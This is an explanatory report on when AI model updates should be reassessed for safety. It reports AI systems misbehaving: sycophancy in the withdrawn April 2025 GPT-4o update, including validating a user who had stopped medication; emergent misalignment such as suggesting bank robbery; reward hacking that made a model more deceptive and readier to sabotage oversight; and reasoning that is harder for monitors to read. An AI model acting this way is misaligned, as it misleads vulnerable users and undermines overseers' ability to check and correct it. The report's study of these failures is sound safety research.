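# Capability changes and behaviour changes as grounds for reassessing AI model updates

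## What an AI update can change, and what reassessing it means

An AI model update is a new version of a model that people already use. This report covers large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers change them often, sometimes under a new version number and sometimes under the old name with little notice to users. Before a major release, the large developers test a model for dangers, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer networks, and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. That explanation is the model's safety justification. It may well still hold after an update changes the model, but somebody has to decide when to check.

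In a reassessment, the developer repeats some or all of the safety assessment because something has changed. A trigger is a condition that obliges the developer to do this. Company policies and public rules word their triggers differently, and much of the difference is whether the triggers cover only what a model can do or also what it tends to do.

### How developers make an update

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, which is the long and expensive part. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. All the training after that is called post-training.

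OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, describes the later steps. OpenAI first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals is used to score the responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each signal represents something the developer wants, such as correctness, safety or user approval. The choice of signals and how much each one counts shape the model's resulting behaviour.

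According to OpenAI, the resulting candidate model goes through several checks before release. Automated tests cover subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and experienced staff talk to the candidate at length to get a feel for it. Safety evaluations follow. In spring 2025, the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Models near the frontier of ability also undergo tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. A small number of users then try the candidate in an A/B test, so the company can compare their ratings and habits with those of people using the old version. If the results look good, the company releases the new model to everyone.

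A point release is an update to an existing model, and it usually repeats only the later part of this sequence. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, often with many small adjustments that staff tested one by one and then combined. Such updates don't require a new base model, because a developer can post-train the same base differently or train the released version a little further. Either way, users get new weights, but the developer doesn't repeat the expensive first stage. When OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, it wrote that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

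A point release can change a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that post-training can substantially improve what a model is able to do. The version number doesn't show whether a release has changed the model's abilities or only its behaviour.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

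A capability is what a model can do when testers draw out its abilities as fully as possible. For example, a model may be able to write a lie that most readers would believe when someone asks for one and works hard to get a good one. A propensity is how often the model behaves in a given way in a given kind of situation, such as how often it tells such a lie in a conversation where nobody asked for one. Affordances are what the model's setting lets it do, including how many people it talks to, which tools it can use and what permissions it has.

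An invented example shows how the three can change separately. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day and lies without being asked to in one of every 10,000, or 100 times a day. If retraining raises the rate to one in 1,000, the model tells 1,000 lies a day, no more skilfully than before. If the developer instead puts the original model into an app with ten times the traffic, it also tells 1,000 lies a day, with the same weights. If the developer trains the original model to lie more convincingly at the old rate, it still tells 100 lies a day, but more people believe them.

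The words "as fully as possible" matter in the definition of capability because a test can badly underestimate a model without elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability with tools, careful prompts or extra training. OpenAI's framework, in a passage that METR reproduces, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. So "the model cannot do this" always means that testers tried to a certain standard and failed to get the model to do it.

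Propensity requires a different kind of test, one in which ability makes no difference. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model would do from what it can do. The model works as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools. The testers give it two tools and tell it explicitly that both achieve the same objective. One tool is safe, and the other is harmful and comes with a warning against using it. The tools are simulated and supply the dangerous ability, so the model's choice reflects inclination rather than skill. The safe tool returns errors even when the model calls it correctly, while the testers add pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

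One of their results shows why the definition of propensity includes "in a given kind of situation", and why a propensity figure is close to meaningless without a description of the situation. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% for choosing harmful tools when the tools' names made the harm plain, and 59.3% when the same tools had bland names, although the tools' functions and the warnings about them were identical.

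There is also a mathematical difference. The standard model of test-taking gives the chance of success at a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the odds turn, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot describe propensities, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. They multiply two such curves:

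P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak to 1. The resulting curve rises to a peak and then falls. The paper's example is risk aversion. A model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model with too little risk aversion chooses the 1% chance of $500, and one with too much chooses the certain $10, so both miss the best option, the 50% chance of $30. If u goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the second curve drops out and the formula becomes the ordinary one for capability.

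A capability delta is the difference in a capability between an updated model and the version it is compared with. Its direction is clear because the new model succeeds at either more tasks or fewer. These tasks include harmful ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. A propensity delta is the same kind of difference in a propensity, but its direction alone does not show whether the model has improved. For example, a model that has become more cautious may be less reckless, or it may be too cautious to be useful.

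### Honesty, sycophancy, refusal and persona

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains rubrics for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. Four propensities matter most for updates to chat assistants.

Honesty is a model's tendency not to assert what it has grounds to treat as false. It differs from accuracy. A model that gets a date wrong because it never learned it lacks knowledge, which is a matter of capability. A model is being dishonest if it gives the right date when asked plainly but a wrong one when that suits the user's argument. Ultracrepidarianism, which Romero and colleagues list as the tendency to answer like an expert without the necessary information, falls between the two. Developers can measure honesty. METR quotes a policy from xAI, the company behind the Grok models, under which xAI accepts a model for deployment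 if its dishonesty rate is below one in two on a test called MASK.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. A model can be sycophantic without saying anything false, for example by encouraging a user to quit a job rashly. OpenAI counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy.

A model's persona is the character it presents, including its tone, its warmth and the opinions it offers. Psychologists would separate this from personality, as Romero and colleagues do. They describe a persona as a bundle of particular attributes, and personality traits as influences on how it comes across. The relevant test when comparing two versions of an assistant is whether the model tends to keep the same character across conversations and versions.

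Refusal, the tendency to decline requests, is both a behaviour and a safeguard against misuse. It can be excessive, as when a model declines a harmless question about household chemicals. When companies test for dangerous capabilities, they try to remove refusals, because testers can't learn what a model knows if it declines to answer. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for testing a version with a negligible rate of safety-based refusals. When companies decide on release, however, they count the same refusals as protection. Under xAI's policy, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry test.

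Suppose an update makes a model refuse fewer questions about weapons. The version without refusals could already answer them, so the capability delta is zero. The propensity delta is large, and a safeguard has become weaker. Refusal counts as a propensity below, but a developer could just as reasonably classify this as a safeguard change, in which case a rule that doesn't mention propensities may still cover it.

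### Levels of reassessment

Repeating a full safety assessment for every point release would take a lot of expert time, so developers work in stages. The first is a light-touch evaluation, a quick and mostly automated test of whether the model needs closer assessment. Passing it does not establish that the model is safe. OpenAI describes a growing suite of automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent updates, alongside expert-led "deep dives".

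If the quick test finds something, the developer can repeat either the parts of the assessment that the change affects or the whole assessment. A full assessment starts from the list of risks. Testers elicit the model's abilities in each risk area and attack its safeguards, and the developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A full assessment may also involve outside testers, who have no stake in the launch date.

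Every stage short of the full assessment compares the update with a reference model, an earlier version that has already been assessed. Anthropic's policy, in the version that METR examined in 2025, used preliminary tests to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. The reference can also be another organisation's model. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have judged to be definitely below that threshold.

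How different an update is depends on which earlier version it is compared with. It may differ very little from the version users had last month but a good deal from the last version that anyone assessed in full.

### The question in dispute

Should only a capability delta trigger reassessment, or should a propensity delta do so too?

Most company policies start from capability. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". The current version, 3.1, introduces "material capability change assessments". The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says these help decide whether a new model version has gained meaningful abilities or performance.

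The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps developers comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must consider more than capabilities when they identify risks. They also examine affordances and propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (to present falsehoods as fact).

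An update can fall into one of four cases. The examples are invented, and "capability rises" means that an ability relevant to safety increases.

| Case | Example | Trigger: capability only | Trigger: capability or propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | The developer compresses the weights to cut running costs, and all test results stay level | No reassessment | No reassessment |
| Capability rises, propensities stay level | After more training on code, the model finds software flaws it used to miss and otherwise behaves as before | Reassessment | Reassessment |
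| Propensities change, capability stays level | A new mix of reward signals makes the model flatter users more, while its maths and coding scores stay level | No reassessment | Reassessment |
| Both change | Training on long tasks makes the model a better programmer and readier to work around restrictions | Reassessment | Reassessment |

The capability and behaviour triggers lead to different decisions about whether to reassess only when behaviour changes and capability does not. When both change, either trigger leads to a reassessment, but the tests can differ. A developer who reassesses because the model has become a better programmer may test for the dangers of better programming and never check whether the model now works around restrictions.

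## How further training changes behaviour while test scores stay level

Training can change a model's behaviour without changing its abilities. A language model could answer most prompts in many ways, and much of post-training only changes which of those answers it gives.

### How a small change of weight flips an answer

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives each reward signal a weight, which is separate from the model's own weights. Software multiplies each signal's score for an answer by that weight and adds up the results, and training favours the answers with the highest totals. With two signals, the total is

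R = w·c + (1 − w)·u

where c is the score for correctness, u is the predicted approval of users, and w is the weight on correctness.

In a hypothetical case, a user shows the model a business plan with a serious flaw and asks for an opinion. The model could explain the flaw candidly, or praise the plan and mention the flaw vaguely near the end.

| Answer | Correctness | User approval | Total at w = 0.60 | Total at w = 0.55 |
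|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.680 | 0.690 |

At a weight of 0.60, the candid answer scores slightly higher than the flattering one. The developer then lowers the weight to 0.55 to make the assistant slightly friendlier, and the flattering answer scores higher. The two answers tie at a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57.

A narrow win is enough to change how often the model flatters. Developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, and with such a penalty there is a standard formula for where training ends up if it runs to completion:

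odds after training = odds before training × exp((R_candid − R_flattering) / β)

The odds are the probability of the candid answer divided by that of the flattering one, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.02. With the old weight, the candid answer leads by 0.020, and the model gives it 73% of the time. With the new weight, it trails by 0.015, and the model gives it 32% of the time.

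The new weight doesn't change which arithmetic answer scores higher. Suppose a right answer scores 1 for correctness, a wrong one scores 0, and users like both equally because both sound sure. The right answer then leads by w, which falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Either lead is easily large enough to keep the right answer ahead, so the model's maths score stays the same. The new weight matters only where the signals favour different answers and the totals are close, as may well happen in advice or in feedback on someone's work. Exams in maths and general knowledge contain few questions like that.

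Real reward systems have more parts. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that combined an empathy score with terms for length and response quality. Adding a signal to a reward is like changing its weight from zero. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 added a signal based on user feedback. Rewarding approval is risky. According to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), answers that match a user's stated view often get higher preference ratings, so training on those ratings can make models less truthful.

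Most of the controlled experiments use a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning. The researchers take a finished model and train it a little further on example answers, which makes it more likely to write similar answers. They shape its behaviour by choosing the examples instead of setting reward weights.

### Training models to be warmer

The closest test of this idea is an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights) to sound warmer. The training data came from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response with more empathy and validating language, under instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers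 compared each original model with its warm version after two passes through the rewritten data.

They used four sets of questions with checkable answers. The warm models made more errors on all of them: 8.6 percentage points more on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. (The article's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

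The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user sounded deferential towards the model. The warm models were also more sycophantic. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. In the article's illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them kindly, while the warm one agrees.

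The warm models scored about the same as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who looked only at these three tests would have seen almost nothing wrong with four of the five models.

The warm models may have lost knowledge or just stopped using it. Their level MMLU scores suggest that they still had it, but MMLU is multiple choice, whereas the trivia test asks for answers in the model's own words. The sycophancy results are clearer evidence of a propensity delta. A model that names the capital of France correctly for one user but agrees with another that it is London has the knowledge and doesn't always use it. The warm models' error rate rose by 6.8 points when the question contained neither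 a belief nor an emotion, and by 12.1 points when it contained both, so about 5 of the 12.1 points depended on what the user had said.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuning itself, rather than the warmth, had caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models' answers were shorter than the originals', averaging 734 characters against 877, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

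Shi and colleagues dispute the Oxford study's conclusion. They built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations from the same public source. They also trained models on the original, unrewritten answers, a control that the Oxford study lacked. This was at least as harmful as training on the warm answers. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 39% to 25% with the original answers and rose slightly, to 41%, with the warm ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 82% to 55% with the original answers and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing on single questions. Ability often fell along with reliability in these runs, so they are not cases of behaviour changing alone.

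Two differences between the studies may explain much of their disagreement. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations. Their sycophancy test also left little room for sycophancy to increase, because the original Llama model resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases.

They then ran a second experiment, and its results support the Oxford study more than the paper's title suggests. This one used 4,803 examples that matched the subjects of the tests. One version of the examples had warm answers throughout, while the "adaptive" version matched the tone to the subject, such as direct for maths and warm for emotional support. The honesty figures come from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

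| Model | Maths score, before and after warm training | Honesty, before and after warm training | Honesty after adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% → 38% | 50% → 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% → 79% | 31% → 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% → 82% | 68% → 55% | 62% |

Maths scores stayed roughly level, but honesty fell in every model that had warm training. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so the Qwen and DeepSeek declines could be partly chance, but Llama's is too large for that. Shi and colleagues are probably right that mismatched data caused the big losses in maths. Mismatch is a less plausible explanation for a fall in honesty after training on matched data, especially since the adaptive version did better in all three models.

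### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and that even harmless examples can do so to some degree. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which they named emergent misalignment.

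Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then asked each trained model 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on bad advice in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on good advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by skimming the training data, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

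The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model receives a score instead of examples to copy. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an automated grader that rewarded wrong answers, and misalignment grew as training went on. This result connects emergent misalignment to the reward-weight example, because a badly chosen signal in one subject changed behaviour in others. When the training data mixed correct and wrong answers, the outcome depended on the share of wrong ones.

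Later work has made emergent misalignment look less regular. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and finds a fairly strong correlation with model size (r = 0.67). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 training sets, finds large differences between models but no clear link to size. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), training on insecure code misaligns only the programming versions of the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. A developer therefore can't use a training set's effect on one model to predict its effect on the next.

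The amount of training also affects behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rises as a model fits the narrow data more closely. They varied the pace of training in several ways and found no run that learned the data equally well and behaved much better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, however, found that in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the narrow task. Both results could be true if the last stretch of training adds little skill but most of the misalignment.

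Part of the effect may come from how researchers count it. In a common scheme, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence count as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, applied this scheme to models fine-tuned on harmless material. A model that had learned aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and one with scatological preferences 4.5%. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. So either harmless training can shift behaviour about as much as some malicious training, or a few per cent of answers will fail the test whatever the model has learned. Researchers can't separate these explanations without also testing the untrained model. The problem matters much less in experiments that report high rates.

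*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds that coherence fell in every model after the narrow training, and that general ability fell in some. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, but weaker evidence that it leaves ability unchanged. The warmth experiments are better evidence for the second claim.

### Persona directions inside the model

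In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, partly explain why training it on bad advice about cars can make it recommend bank robbery. Some character traits correspond to a direction in these numbers, roughly as north-east is a direction on a map. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more of the trait appears in the model's answer.

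Anthropic's researchers call such a direction a persona vector. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Software uses this to produce one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

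Researchers can then "steer" the model while it runs, without changing its weights, by adding a multiple of the vector, α·v, to its activations. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

Wang and colleagues looked for directions that had become more active after training on bad advice. They narrowed 2.1 million candidates to ten that strongly controlled misalignment, and called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Some misaligned reasoning models described themselves in their written reasoning as having another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

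The same pattern appears in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the possibility that a direction found in a misaligned model might be a by-product of the misalignment. It extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effect with that of random directions.

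A small amount of fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour so much because the base model has already learned from its training text how villains, flatterers and careful doctors talk. Fine-tuning only has to make one of those characters more active, which takes far fewer examples than teaching a new skill and need not affect the model's knowledge of chemistry or algebra.

Repair can be quick for the same reason. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and repaired models, and found that both processes were highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that some of the internal changes reported as signs of misalignment did not consistently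 track the models' behaviour. These findings don't overturn the steering results, in which researchers changed the activations directly and saw the behaviour change, but they are a reason to distrust a quick fix until someone has tested it on answers of a different length and style.

### When behavioural training stays narrow

Narrow training does not always affect a model's wider behaviour, as developers find when they try to give a model a good character. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internals, reports that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research plans, but it concerns models that the company releases, which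 gives it a weight that experiments on small open models lack.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the same company, reports a more encouraging result. AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each method had to improve several public safety tests with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The models largely kept their general abilities. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) is more confident, stating that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

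These results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues showed that a fix for deception carries over to other tests of deception, while Lindsey's complaint is about character, which should show in situations that nobody thought to test. For reassessment, this means that a changed score on one behavioural test is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed elsewhere. An updated model may score much higher on the developer's honesty test but behave just as before when it works on a user's spreadsheet. A short test could also miss a change altogether if it used the wrong questions. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a single misaligned model could score anywhere from 73 to 99 out of 100 for harmlessness, depending on the question.

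Point releases also come in series, so small changes could add up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this by training models repeatedly on generated data. With supervised fine-tuning, traits mostly persisted or faded, and the few cases of growth depended on fragile settings. Continual preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers and each round starts from the result of the last, could amplify a trait while the model stayed coherent. Restarting from the base model each round removed the effect. A developer who post-trains the same base afresh for each release therefore seems to run less risk of gradual drift than one who keeps training the released version. The paper used only 12 questions per trait and fairly small training sets, so its results are a reason to check products for drift but don't show how much drift they have.

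### When ability and behaviour change together

Many updates change capability and behaviour at once, and reasoning training is likely to do this. For example, developers train models on programming tasks using software that runs the code and scores it. This makes the model a better programmer, but it also rewards any trick that earns the score without doing the work, such as writing code only to pass the checks. Researchers call this reward hacking. The same training run may therefore make a model more skilled and more inclined to cheat.

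Wang and colleagues studied how reward hacking on real programming tasks affects a model's other behaviour. They found no broad misalignment of the kind that leads models to suggest robbing a bank, but the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies would worry someone who relies on the model's reports of its own work.

Lindsey gives a recent example of a new ability that makes behaviour harder to check. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Being able to solve a problem without writing out the reasoning is a capability, and how often a model does so in ordinary use is a propensity. When both increase, people who monitor the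 model by reading its reasoning get less information, even if the model's intentions are no worse.

Capability and honesty can also fall together, as they did in the first round of experiments by Shi and colleagues. A rule that calls for reassessment only when capability rises would not apply in that case, even though the model had become less honest.

### From experiments to commercial updates

The experiments show that a developer can change a model's behaviour while leaving its general test scores almost level. They don't measure how often commercial updates do this, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower rate than in the experiments.

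The training in most of these studies is cruder than a company's. Every example in a set has the same fault or the same tone, and nothing else in the training counteracts it. A commercial update combines many kinds of data and several reward signals, and staff test the candidate before release. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people, as opposed to generated wrong answers, produced broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on real answers from a chemistry forum, even the most popular ones, though the least popular had a stronger effect. Real data is evidently not safe by default, but a misalignment rate from a laboratory study is not a forecast for the next version of ChatGPT.

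Ibrahim and colleagues similarly note that companies may have more sophisticated ways to train warm models that preserve accuracy, and that messages combining sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare in practice. On the other hand, they trained on ordinary conversations, while a company building a companion app might use much more intimate ones. Their main tests used questions with a correct answer, but they also found early evidence that warm models giving personal advice are more likely to affirm users when they should not.

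Level scores on MMLU and GSM8K also call for some caution, because these are ordinary exams of general knowledge and school maths. They do not measure what testers could get a model to do in areas such as cyberattacks or biology. The Oxford study did not include tests of that kind, and its purpose did not require them. A company that wants to claim an update changed only the model's manner would need those harder tests, or a good argument that the new training could not have affected their results.

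Behaviour could also differ by chance from one training run to the next. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used a single run for each combination of model and data, so its margins of error don't include this variation. A company usually releases one model from one final run. Two runs with the same data and reward weights could produce models that differ in how much they flatter, so a developer who tested the first model would still have to test the second.

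## What point releases changed: GPT-4o in April 2025 and later models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then explained in some detail how the update had passed the company's checks. For later models, the evidence comes mostly from system cards (which some companies call model cards), where developers report the results of their safety tests.

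### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

The April update was one of a series aimed at personality and helpfulness, and OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including more recent data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory.

The new reward signal used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and its account contains no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem more simply to the company's focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little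 on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health, but did not make clear whether a bad result could block a release. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff were researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the process.

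The update did well on most of OpenAI's existing checks. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the new version. Only the staff who tried it by hand had doubts. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

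OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few testers' impressions, even though it had done well in automated tests and A/B tests. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers. The A/B test was a particularly poor check, because the preference for agreeable answers that had skewed the training was also likely to skew users' ratings.

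OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Users had little warning of the update because OpenAI had not announced it beforehand and explained too little about the changes in its release notes.

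Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of what ChatGPT told users. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation it insisted they were a messenger from God. Users chose which conversations to post, so these reports show that the model could respond this way but not how often it did. Still, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare fault would have affected many of them.

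The brief also describes more severe cases from a New York Times investigation, including a man with a history of serious mental illness who died after charging at police officers with a knife. It doesn't show that these cases involved the April version, which was in use for only a few days. Some may well have involved versions that OpenAI had no plans to withdraw.

OpenAI published no capability scores for the GPT-4o update, so it is unclear whether only the model's behaviour changed. More recent data and better use of memory could have made the model slightly more able at some tasks. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update raised severe risks such as cyberattacks, so a rule that covered only dangerous capabilities would almost certainly not have flagged it. A rule that also covered propensities would have flagged it only if somebody had been measuring the relevant propensity.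 OpenAI did test behaviour before the release, and the results looked good.

### OpenAI's pledge and what followed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. Its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

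For the first few months, outsiders could not check most of this. In July 2025 a Georgetown Law brief noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It was also unclear who had approved the release and what tests had confirmed the repair. The rollback could only restore the previous GPT-4o, and OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update. Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, whom the brief quotes from Fortune, thought a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies train and release models.

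By 2026, OpenAI was telling users far more about some updates than it had about the GPT-4o update. *Deployment safety*, its index of safety reports, lists separate documents for updates that kept a model's name, such as a new version of GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an update earlier that month, has sections on whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and deceive users, and on refusals, hallucinations and mental health.

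OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment evaluations, a type of behaviour test, that could block even internal use of the model. But OpenAI introduced them largely because Astra can carry out cyberattacks and act on its own, so they are evidence of a stricter process in general rather than of a check on flattery.

A release in August 2026 is a harder test of the pledge. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday model in ChatGPT, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for this release, includes a test in which software plays a user and steers the model through long, difficult conversations about self-harm. GPT-5.5 Instant had complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.7% of its messages, but GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 90.1%, so the share of messages breaking the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called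 the decline statistically significant. It still released the model, noting that it had not seen more bad responses in online experiments, and said it would keep monitoring and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

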